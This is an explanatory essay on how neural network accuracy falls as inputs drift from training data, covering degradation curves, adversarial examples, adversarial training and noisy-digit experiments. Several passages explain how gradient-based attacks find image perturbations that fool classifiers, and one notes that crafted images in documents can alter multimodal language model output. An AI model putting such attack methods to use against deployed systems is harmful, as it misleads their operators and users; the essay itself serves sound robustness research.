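# Do neural networks fail gracefully or abruptly as inputs move away from their training data?

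## What it means to fail gracefully or abruptly

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, learns from tens of thousands of small images, each labelled with the correct digit. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed, and the network receives inputs that were not among the examples. Researchers call these inputs in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different one. Distribution shift is the difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it now receives.

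Performance usually drops under distribution shift, but how it drops is a harder question. Accuracy might decline gradually as the inputs grow less familiar, or hold steady and then collapse. The network's confidence might fall along with its accuracy, which would give some warning, or it might stay high. A system can also fail by competently doing something nobody wanted. These differences matter to whoever runs the system, because a slow and visible decline leaves time to bring in a fallback, meaning the simpler system, safe action or person that takes over when the model is no longer reliable.

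In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) made eleven versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One was clean, and the other ten had random noise on every pixel. The noise grew in equal steps until its standard deviation (its typical size) reached 0.8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They trained small networks on the clean version and the faintest noisy one, then tested them on the rest. The noise level is an example of severity, which is the amount of one kind of shift on a stated scale. For other shifts, the scale might be an angle of rotation or the length of a text. A plot of performance against severity is called a degradation curve.

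Degradation is graceful when each small increase in severity reduces performance only slightly. A cliff is a short range of severity in which most of the performance is lost. Some of the noisy-digit networks lost around thirty percentage points of accuracy from one noise level to the next, which looks much more like a cliff. Most benchmarks could not have revealed such a drop. Li and colleagues point out that a benchmark with one ordinary test set and one shifted test set gives only two points on the curve of performance against severity, and a gentle slope fits two points as well as a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

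### Failure thresholds

A network shown an image of a 4 assigns a probability to each of the ten digits and answers with the most probable one. As noise is added to the image, the probability of "4" might fall gradually from 0.95 to 0.5 while that of "9" rises. The answer stays "4" until "9" becomes more probable, and the severity of noise at which this happens is the image's failure threshold. Each input therefore changes abruptly from right to wrong even if the probabilities change smoothly, so accuracy can decline gradually only when many inputs fail at different severities.

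Suppose, for now, that an image stays wrong once it has gone wrong. The images that the network still gets right at severity *s* are then exactly those whose thresholds lie above *s*:

accuracy at severity *s* = share of inputs whose failure threshold exceeds *s*

This is a survival curve like those used in medicine, with severity in place of age. Another term borrowed from survival analysis is the hazard rate. When the horizontal axis counts the steps of a long task, the hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far.

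For example, the thresholds might follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of either 0.5 (a narrow spread) or 2 (a wide one).

| Severity | Accuracy, narrow spread (0.5) | Accuracy, wide spread (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 100% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 7 | almost 0% | 15.9% |

Severity 4 is two standard deviations below the average threshold in the narrow case, but only half a standard deviation below it in the wide case. About 95% of the inputs fail between severities 4 and 6 with the narrow spread, and between 1 and 9 with the wide one. The average threshold determines where accuracy falls, and the spread determines how steeply. At its steepest point, the narrow curve loses about 80 percentage points of accuracy per unit of severity, compared with about 20 for the wide curve.

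The shape of a degradation curve depends on both the network and the test set. A test set of near-identical images, all with about the same threshold, will produce a cliff, while the same network may show a gentle slope on a more varied set. Graceful failure is also not necessarily better. Up to severity 5, the network with the cliff is more accurate, by almost 29 points at severity 4. The graceful network starts failing much earlier, and about 0.6% of its inputs have thresholds below zero, meaning it gets them wrong even when they are clean.

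The study of adversarial examples is one area of research where the assumption that a wrong answer stays wrong holds exactly. To make an adversarial example, someone searches for a small change to an input that makes the model get it wrong. If a change fools the model, an attacker who is allowed larger changes can still use it, so the model can be fooled on that input at every higher limit. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of the limit on the size of the change, whereas earlier evaluations had fixed one limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) makes such a curve the main evaluation tool but cautions that real attacks only estimate it.

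*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) constructs an example in which the size of the input change tested determines which of two classifiers does better. At one size, the first classifier makes no errors and the second is wrong on half its inputs. At twice that size, the first is wrong on every input, while the second is still wrong on half. An input's threshold is the smallest change that causes an error. All of the first classifier's thresholds lie between the two sizes, while half of the second's lie below the smaller size and half above the larger.

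### Where the account needs repair

Outside the attack setting, a network's answer can go from right to wrong and back again as severity increases. Random noise might make a 4 look like a 9 at one level, while a fresh draw at the next level leaves it legible as a 4. Rotation does this more systematically. A 6 turned far enough looks like a 9, but an 8 turned upside down looks like an 8 again. Accuracy is still the share of inputs the network gets right at each severity, but it can't be described by a single failure threshold for each input, and the curve can rise as well as fall.

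Accuracy also seldom reaches zero. A network that receives pure static still has to name a digit, and with ten equally common digits it will be right about one time in ten. The repair is to treat inputs past their threshold as guesses that come out right with some probability *c*:

accuracy = share above threshold + *c* × share below threshold

With *c* at 0.1, the narrow example gives 98.0%, 55% and 12.0% at severities 4, 5 and 6. The drop is still abrupt, but it now levels off at 10% instead of zero.

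Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, at ten levels each, and ran five standard image classifiers on the results. Under one kind of blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. Many of those photographs apparently had no failure threshold within the range of blur that Lohn tried.

### What counts as abrupt

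How steep a curve looks depends on how one numbers the horizontal axis. Li and colleagues allow their degrees of shift to take any values that keep the same order. That is reasonable for ranking test sets, but it leaves "steep" without a fixed meaning. In the narrow example, suppose severity is the standard deviation of the noise. If another researcher plots its square, the variance, severities 4, 5 and 6 become 16, 25 and 36. The stretch over which accuracy falls from 97.7% to 2.3% grows from 40% to 80% as long as the distance from zero to the midpoint, so the fall looks half as steep. Relabeling each severity with the share of accuracy already lost there would turn any steadily falling curve into a straight line.

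Lohn tested networks on photographs partly covered by a square and plotted accuracy against the length of the square's side. The covered area grows as the square of that length, so accuracy was expected to fall slowly at first and then faster, whatever the network did. Lohn also covered about the same area at each step with many small patches, and accuracy fell almost linearly at first and then flattened out. Because the steps match in the two tests, the choice of axis cannot explain the difference between them, and the networks did handle scattered patches worse than one big one.

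Changing the scale used to measure distance from the training data can change the shape of a single curve, but it doesn't change comparisons of this kind. In the worked example, the range over which the narrow-spread network fails (4 to 6) lies inside the range over which the wide-spread one fails (1 to 9), and this remains true on any scale that keeps the order. For somebody operating a system, the scale that matters is often time. A network that fails gradually as fog gets denser can still fail suddenly if the fog arrives in two seconds.

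The vertical axis matters just as much. It usually shows accuracy, but it could also show confidence, the probability that the network gives to its own answer. Calibration is the agreement between that probability and how often the network is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%. If accuracy declines gradually while confidence stays flat, the network makes more confident errors, which are wrong answers given a high probability, and someone monitoring only confidence would not see the decline. Accuracy could also drop sharply just after confidence has fallen, in which case the system could abstain, declining to answer or passing the case on when an error is likely. Dymond (2021), in *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields*, sees the problem more in the overconfidence of the errors than in the errors themselves.

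Harm is a third candidate for the vertical axis, and probably the one most people care about. It need not follow accuracy closely. A clerk in a sorting office can correct two misread envelopes a minute but not twenty, so a smooth decline in accuracy can cause a sudden backlog. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. If a test gives credit only when every digit of a long number is right, its scores will fall faster than the same network's accuracy on single digits.

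### Damaged networks and shifted inputs

The idea that neural networks fail gracefully is much older than the study of distribution shift, and it began as a claim about damage to the network rather than unfamiliar inputs. Rosenblatt (1958) analysed the perceptron, an early neural network, and concluded that its memory was spread across many of its internal cells, so removing some of them would mildly weaken all of its associations rather than delete a particular one. H. D. Block later plotted this effect in the paper printed just before Block, Knight and Rosenblatt's *Analysis of a Four-Layer Series-Coupled Perceptron. II* (1962). His degradation curve has damage on the horizontal axis and shows how well a perceptron with 240 such cells told the letter E from the letter X after losing half of them, then three quarters, then more.

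The phrase "graceful degradation" appears in Rumelhart (1986), in the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that did much to revive interest in neural networks. Rumelhart cited patients with brain lesions or Alzheimer's disease, who tend to get gradually worse as they lose neurons, with no single critical point at which performance breaks down. Rumelhart contrasted this with a conventional program, where one broken instruction among thousands can be catastrophic, and described graceful degradation as a natural characteristic of the networks in the book. Researchers of the period also used the phrase for memory networks that find the right item from a partly wrong cue. This use concerns errors in the input rather than damage to the network, and it involves a failure threshold, because retrieval works only until the errors bring the cue closer to some other stored item.

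*Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) describes confusing fault tolerance with robustness as a common misunderstanding. In the paper's terms, fault tolerance concerns broken parts, such as a dead connection or a neuron with inaccurate output, and robustness concerns noisy inputs. A network can have the first without the second. Suppose that 100 internal units each add one point to the score for the correct digit, and that the best rival digit has 60 points. If ten units fail, the correct digit still wins, 90 to 60. But if all the units work and the image is dimmed so that each contributes only 0.55 of a point, while the rival's score stays the same, the correct digit loses, 60 to 55. Spare capacity protects against independent failures in a few units, but a shift in the input can push all of them in the same direction at once, leaving too few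 unaffected units to compensate.

The old claim needs qualifying even for damage. In the same example, the answer survives the loss of 39 units and fails at the loss of the 41st, and if most inputs have about the same margin, they will fail together. Kulakov and colleagues allow that performance may hold up under limited faults and then drop abruptly past a certain number. One earlier study they review reported that a Hopfield network, a type of memory network, could tolerate losses of up to 40%, while others found that tolerance varied with the training method and the network's initial state.

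Both senses are still in use. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, put each neuron on its own cheap microcontroller and argue on theoretical grounds that the network keeps its accuracy when up to 15% of its neurons have failed. Dymond uses graceful degradation in machine learning to mean limiting the loss of performance as data move further from the training distribution. Dymond's survey treats this as a goal that engineers have yet to reach, whereas in 1986 the phrase described a property that networks were supposed to have by nature.

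### Brittle systems

Engineers call the opposite of graceful failure brittleness. Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh's *Brittle System Analysis* defines a system as brittle if its performance declines suddenly and steeply once its inputs exceed a specified tolerance or its surroundings exceed specified limits. In its terms, borrowed from materials science, hardness is the level of performance within tolerance, ductility is the level outside it, and brittleness is the ratio of hardness to ductility. In the worked example, with the tolerance set at severity 4 and performance measured by the area under each curve, the narrow-spread network has a brittleness of about 4.0 and the wide-spread one about 2.6. Bush and colleagues also expect components that perform better within tolerance to make a system more brittle beyond it. The worked example shows the same trade-off, although there it follows from holding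 the average threshold fixed.

In infrastructure research, *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) describes a brittle system as one that collapses suddenly, instead of adapting, when disruptions push it past a threshold. By that standard, a network with fixed weights does poorly even if its performance declines gradually, because it does not adapt.

Lohn found that image classifiers mostly lost accuracy gradually as photographs were degraded, and disputes the common claim that neural networks are brittle. Lohn takes brittleness to mean that networks work very well within some bounds and break readily outside them, and disagrees with both parts. Even on ordinary test data, the best image classifiers of 2020 erred more than once per hundred images, far too often for most safety-critical uses. The evidence for gradual decline is weaker, because the accuracy curves differed in shape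 between degradations and sometimes between networks, a few were fairly sudden, and Lohn chose some of the severity ranges with human eyesight in mind.

A trained network also differs in kind from the systems that Bush and colleagues studied, which included communications links and telephone networks. Engineers specify the tolerance of such systems before building them, but nobody does this for a trained network. Its training data imply some boundary, but the only way to find where a particular answer changes is to keep altering the input until it does.

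## How close errors lie to correct inputs: geometry and adversarial attacks

Probability theory sets a general limit on how far accuracy can fall under distribution shift. The limit holds for any network, provided that the labelling rule stays fixed, meaning that the same input has the same correct answer before and after the shift. Call the two sources of inputs P and Q. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs:

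TV(P, Q) = maximum over all sets *A* of |P(*A*) − Q(*A*)|

The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that have no inputs in common. A network's error rates on P and Q can differ by at most this distance. To prove this, let *E* be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong, which is the same under both sources because the labelling rule is fixed. The error rates are P(*E*) and Q(*E*), and since *E* is one of the sets *A* in the definition, they differ by at most TV(P, Q).

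If a shift grows slowly by this measure, accuracy can only fall slowly. But the measure grows quickly when inputs consist of many numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose each number independently follows a normal distribution, and the shift raises each by a tenth of its standard deviation. The total variation distance is then 2Φ(*D*/2) − 1, where *D* is 0.1 times the square root of the count of numbers, and Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. This distance is about 0.04 for a single number (*D* = 0.1) and about 0.99 for the whole image (*D* = 5.54).

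The jump comes from averaging. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation is hard to notice in one number, but the average of 3,072 numbers varies about 55 times less than any one of them, so the same change is obvious in the average. A network that erred exactly when average brightness was above the midpoint between the two sources would go from 0.3% errors to 99.7%, while a network that ignored brightness might lose no accuracy. The bound has to allow for both, so it guarantees almost nothing under a shift that most people would call slight.

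Other ways of measuring the shift give bounds that look more reassuring. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. In their bound for ordinary training, the shift adds a term equal to this distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the loss (the penalty for a bad answer) can change as an input moves. The bound is useful only if that rate is small. Accuracy has no such maximum rate, because an answer jumps from right to wrong at a boundary, and adversarial examples show that even a network's smoothly varying probabilities can change very steeply.

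### How an attacker finds an error

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues were the first to document adversarial examples systematically. They found that changes too small for people to see could make the best image classifiers of the time misclassify images, and that networks with other designs and training data often misclassified the same altered images.

The usual search method, projected gradient descent, adapts the way networks are trained. Training calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the pixel values so that the loss rises. After each small step, the program trims the total change if it exceeds a permitted limit. The limit may apply to the straight-line distance from the original image or to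 the largest change in any one colour value. In the second case, a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such searches succeed because networks respond almost linearly to small changes. Suppose a score depends equally strongly on each of 3,072 input values. If each value moves up or down at random by the same small amount, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 55 times the effect of one value (roughly the square root of 3,072). An attacker who changes each value by the same amount, but always in the direction that harms the score, moves it by 3,072 times the effect of one value.

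Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack can miss errors.

### Gradual under noise, abrupt under attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether errors lie closer to ordinary images than you would expect from how often networks err in random noise. They began with the simplest case, in which the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

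Take an image at distance *d* from the boundary, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The answer is wrong when this variable exceeds *d*, so the error rate μ is Φ(−*d*/σ). Solving for the distance gives

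*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. In an example that Ford and colleagues give, a network errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so there is an error at distance 0.23. The noisy copies are much further away. Their typical distance from the original is σ times the square root of 3,072, or 5.54, and the network still gets 99% of them right.

With the boundary held at 0.23, the same formula gives the error rate at other noise levels:

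| Noise σ | Typical distance of a noisy copy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 0.0002% |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | about 1% |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 22.2 | 28% |

The same boundary produces both gradual and abrupt failure, depending on how the input moves. An attack moves the image straight towards the boundary, and the answer changes from right to wrong at 0.23. Random noise moves copies of the image different distances towards the boundary, so the error rate rises smoothly even for this one image, and eventually levels off near 50%.

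Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger ones in a thousand classes). For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produced 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. Most results lay close to the predicted line, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. They plotted medians over groups of 50 images, so the fit describes typical images better than individual ones. For one picture of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest "miniature poodle" error, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

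The network gave the correct class a probability of 99.9995% on another of their images. At a distance of 0.12 from that image it preferred a wrong class, and moving another 0.07 in the same direction raised the wrong class's probability to 99%. When probabilities change this steeply, an operator would learn nothing from a bound like that of Li, Mao and colleagues about shifts that move images by more than about 0.2.

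The network that departed furthest from the formula had undergone adversarial training. Each step of this training searches for the most harmful change to an image within a set limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. The nearest errors that Ford and colleagues could find for this network were further away than the formula predicted from its performance in noise. A boundary that curves around the image could explain this, because noise would then cause errors in many directions even though none was especially close. Ford and colleagues may also have missed some closer errors.

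The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of every shape, though it concerns the noisy images and not the clean one. Suppose a share μ of the noisy copies, less than half, are errors, and expand the error set to include every point within a distance ε of it. Of all sets with probability μ, half-spaces gain the least from this expansion, and their probability grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). This reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), so for an error set of any shape, at least half of the noisy images lie within that distance of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, the distance is about 0.23, whatever the network's design or training.

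The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit. Such networks can push errors much farther away only by making fewer errors in noise, and the required error rate falls quickly as the distance grows. Keeping errors 5 units away from typical noisy images at σ = 0.6 would require an error rate below one in 10¹⁵.

Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken. Those defences had obstructed the gradient search without removing the errors, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. But resistance to attacks does not always come with better accuracy in noise. One adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits resisted small attacks but got only 78.2% of digits right in noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier in the same noise. It had apparently learned to cut off pixel values at a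 threshold, which made its boundary far from flat.

### What adversarial training does to the curve

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and an adversarially trained one of the same design. Their results at different limits on attack size can be read as two degradation curves, one for each classifier, with attack size as the measure of severity.

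| Largest change to a colour value | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 1/255 | 66.5% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 1.4% |

The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell sharply, from 66.5% to 3.7%, as the limit on changes rose from 1/255 to 3/255. Changes of either size are far too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training moved the fall to much larger changes, where doubling the limit reduced accuracy from 61.6% to 14.2%. It also made the fall more gradual when measured in colour steps, but hardly at all when measured in ratios. This is roughly what we would expect if adversarial training multiplied each image's failure threshold by a similar factor, although so few measurements can't establish that.

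The protection lowered accuracy on clean images by about six points, and it doesn't extend to every kind of shift. Ford and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on a benchmark of everyday corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. Its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. But under the most severe loss of contrast, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, and in the densest fog it was 44.2%, compared with 76.6%.

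### Why the boundary is so close

High dimension alone doesn't explain adversarial examples, since people classify the same images, with the same number of pixels, and the attacks don't fool them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises theorems showing that however one divides a high-dimensional sphere or cube into a few sizable classes, most points lie near a point of another class. But these theorems assume that inputs are spread fairly evenly over the space. In a version that *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reviews, the guarantee weakens as the inputs of a class become more concentrated in one region, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

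Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, and non-robust if a small deliberate change to the input can destroy that agreement. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so networks learn to use non-robust features as well as robust ones. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without changing anything that people notice.

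To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 photographs slightly until an ordinary network assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the results would look like mislabelled photographs, such as dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the wrong classes at random and 43.7% when every class had its own fixed wrong label, compared with 10% for guessing. In the version with fixed labels, the visible content of the photographs pointed to the wrong answer, so what the network learned about the real classes must have come from the tiny alterations. This would also explain why attacks designed for one network can fool another, since separately trained networks can pick up the same fragile patterns.

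Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), but they found adversarial examples that don't fit the explanation. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an attack exploits a real pattern in the data, these copies should react to it too. By the loosest of three cut-offs, the copies barely reacted to 64.3% of the successful attacks at a limit of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest attacks therefore seem to rely mostly on peculiarities of one particular network, and larger ones on patterns that many networks share.

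Other work suggests that fragile features aren't the only cause. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* studies networks with random weights, which have learned no features. Some researchers point instead to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap. In small artificial networks, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that vulnerability generally rose with overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that overlap is sufficient for vulnerability, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

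Attacks may also push images off the data manifold, the thin set of inputs that the source of the training data could have produced. Nobody can say exactly where this set ends for photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by generating drawings of a single curve and training a network on 66 million of them to tell whether the curve crosses itself. The network classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly, but barely visible changes to the pixels cut its accuracy to 12.86%. They then let the attack change only the numbers that generate the curve, so that every attacked image was still one the generator could have produced. Accuracy stayed at 94.8% under the most effective such attack, and the remaining errors tended to involve curves that people would also find hard.

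This is good evidence that leaving the manifold matters, although the restricted attack also had fewer numbers to adjust (1,200 instead of 3,600). Kindermans and Staats found further support in training on noisy drawings, which raised accuracy under the pixel attack to 92.84%, because such training expands the set of familiar inputs to include the attacked images. But the same improvement would also be expected under the half-space account, since a network that makes fewer errors in noise should have boundaries farther from correct inputs, so this result doesn't favour either explanation. Noise training was also less effective on larger images. Accuracy under attack was 88.52% with four times as many pixels and the same change per pixel, and Kindermans and Staats note that noise training has helped much less on photographs.

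Salvatore and colleagues measured the region of image space that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, including pictures of dogs. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions.

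Their method may account for part of this correlation. They sampled each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. Small changes to the noise are enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples keep most of their initial randomness and appear to spread in every direction.

These explanations are largely compatible. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that attacks use them. The curve drawings came from a known process with no obvious hidden clues to the answer, so fragile features are probably not the main reason attacks on them succeed.

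### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers are still much easier to fool than people. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones:

| Test | Best robust model, under attack | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
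|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, changes up to 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 grew with network size and the amount of data but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that classifiers that resist attack do not necessarily sort images as people do.

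Multimodal language models, which accept images along with text, have the same weakness. They use a vision encoder, a network that converts the image into a form the language model can use. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks on the image reduced the performance of models without robust encoders to near zero. Encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial training on images and text improved answers to questions about attacked images by an average of 11.7%, compared with simpler ways of adding a robust encoder. Randomly transforming the image before the model received it brought unprotected models up to a similar level, though an attacker who expected this could look for changes that still work after the transformations.

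*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a crafted image in a document can change a model's text output, and that defences for multimodal systems are not yet well established. Attackers can also mislead language models with text alone, by searching over wording instead of pixels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that larger language models have not been consistently harder to attack.

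### Errors that exist and errors that occur

A successful attack shows that an error exists within a certain distance of an input, but not how often the network will make that error. In the half-space example, the attacker succeeds at a distance of 0.23. Random noise of the same typical length would have a σ of about 0.004 and would cause an error with probability Φ(−55), which is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰.

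Most real shifts fall between random noise and a deliberate attack, because haze or a new camera changes many pixels in a related way. Suppose a shift raises every pixel value by 0.1, which moves each image by 5.54. If the shift's direction is unrelated to the boundary, it will typically move an image only about 0.1 towards or away from it, so an image 0.23 from the boundary will stay on the correct side. But if just over 4% of the movement is directly towards the boundary, the network's answer for that image will change.

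Ordinary image processing can have this effect without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, trained on noisy images, on severely noisy photographs. It got 57% right, but only 10% on JPEG-compressed versions of the same images, although people can hardly see the difference. It identified one picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression and as a submarine afterwards.

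An operator who expects attacks should assume that almost every input lies close to one the network gets wrong, and that an attacker can cause errors without any gradual decline in performance beforehand. If nobody is searching for errors, the distance to the nearest one is a poor guide to reliability, so the operator has to measure how often the network fails under the shifts it is likely to encounter.

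## Experiments that increase one kind of shift step by step

The most direct way to find the shape of a degradation curve is to keep the task and the test images the same, apply one kind of shift in small steps, and measure a trained network's accuracy at each step. Since nothing else changes, any loss of accuracy must come from the shift, and the intermediate steps show how large the shift is when accuracy falls.

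Without intermediate steps, a gradual rise in error can look the same as an abrupt one. In *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks, which process data points along with the links between them, to predict a number for each point. They tested the networks on data like the training data and on "extreme" data, whose average had moved by about five standard deviations. The smallest network's mean squared error rose from 2.77 to 691, which they describe as a collapse. But the error could have grown smoothly with the square of the shift, reaching about 30 after one standard deviation and 113 after two. It could also have stayed near 2.77 until just before five standard deviations and then jumped.

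Yan and colleagues also corrupted a growing share of the training labels, using intermediate steps that their test of input shift lacked. At one strength of corruption, the error was 3.49 with clean labels, 3.65 with 30% of them corrupted, and 4.69, 5.02 and 5.23 at 40%, 50% and 60%. They call this a phase transition in the title and a gradual change in the results. Readers can compare both descriptions with these numbers, which they can't do for the input shift.

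### Noisy digits in eleven steps

In the noisy-digit experiment by Li and colleagues, the images range from level 0 (clean) to level 10 (noisiest), and the networks trained only on levels 0 and 1. They tried ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help networks cope with data from new sources. For each method, they trained 20 versions with different starting weights and settings. The figures below are averages over the three versions that did best at level 4.

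| Network and training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-50, CAD | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. CAD discourages the network from recording which training set an image came from. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier with about 25 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 370,000 in the small network.

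With ordinary training, the larger network stayed accurate under stronger noise but then lost accuracy just as steeply. The small network lost 30 points between levels 4 and 5, and ResNet-50 lost 29 between levels 5 and 6. A bell-shaped distribution of failure thresholds, with one guess in ten correct beyond the threshold, reproduces both sets of figures to within four points, though three levels are too few to test the bell shape. The average threshold is about level 4.9 for the small network and 6.0 for ResNet-50, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.1 levels. The same calculation for the small network with Mixup gives an average of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9, so Mixup moved the fall to stronger noise and made it more gradual. ResNet-50 didn't get the same benefit, and lost 36 points between levels 4 and 5 when trained with Mixup.

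Choosing versions by their accuracy at level 4 favours networks that happen to do unusually well there, which probably exaggerates the drop to level 5. Sampling error can't explain drops of 30 points, though, because it was around half a point with 10,000 test images at each level.

The choice of level also affects which method looks best. Among the small networks, CAD was slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 but more than ten points behind at level 6. Across all the methods, the networks that did best under mild noise were often significantly worse than others under strong noise.

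### Fragile features as a cause of cliffs

Li and colleagues attribute the abrupt failure to fragile features, similar to those that help explain adversarial examples. For these digits, the features were apparently small local details. A network that relies on them does well until noise destroys them, and then it fails. The noise is random, not chosen to exploit a weakness as in an adversarial attack.

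Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Averaging *n* pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of √*n*, so a feature that averages 9 pixels has a third of the noise of a single pixel, and one that averages 81 has a ninth. If both features carry equally strong signals, the larger one can tolerate three times as much noise as the smaller one. Handwritten digits also have strokes of similar width, and every pixel receives the same strength of noise, so local details in most images should become illegible at about the same noise level. Most images would then have similar failure thresholds, which would produce a cliff.

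The direct evidence comes from heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to a network's answer. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training, the worst method at level 10, with CAD, the best. On example digits at levels 0 and 7, the ordinary network relied on local details, while the CAD network relied more on the overall shape. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence, because the two networks differ in more than the features they use. A stronger test would destroy local details while preserving the overall shape. If CAD reliably taught networks to use overall shape, it should also help ResNet-50, yet its ResNet-50 versions did much worse than ordinary training in the table above.

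Li and colleagues say that the point where performance breaks down and how fast it falls there depend on the task and the kind of shift. Their account is a reasonable explanation of why performance drops abruptly as digits get noisier, but it can't predict where the drop will occur.

### Training on the strongest shift

Li and colleagues tested whether training on the worst conditions a system will meet could avoid the problem. They trained networks on clean images combined with images from a single level of shift. This worked for noisy digits, and networks trained on strong noise also handled all the milder levels.

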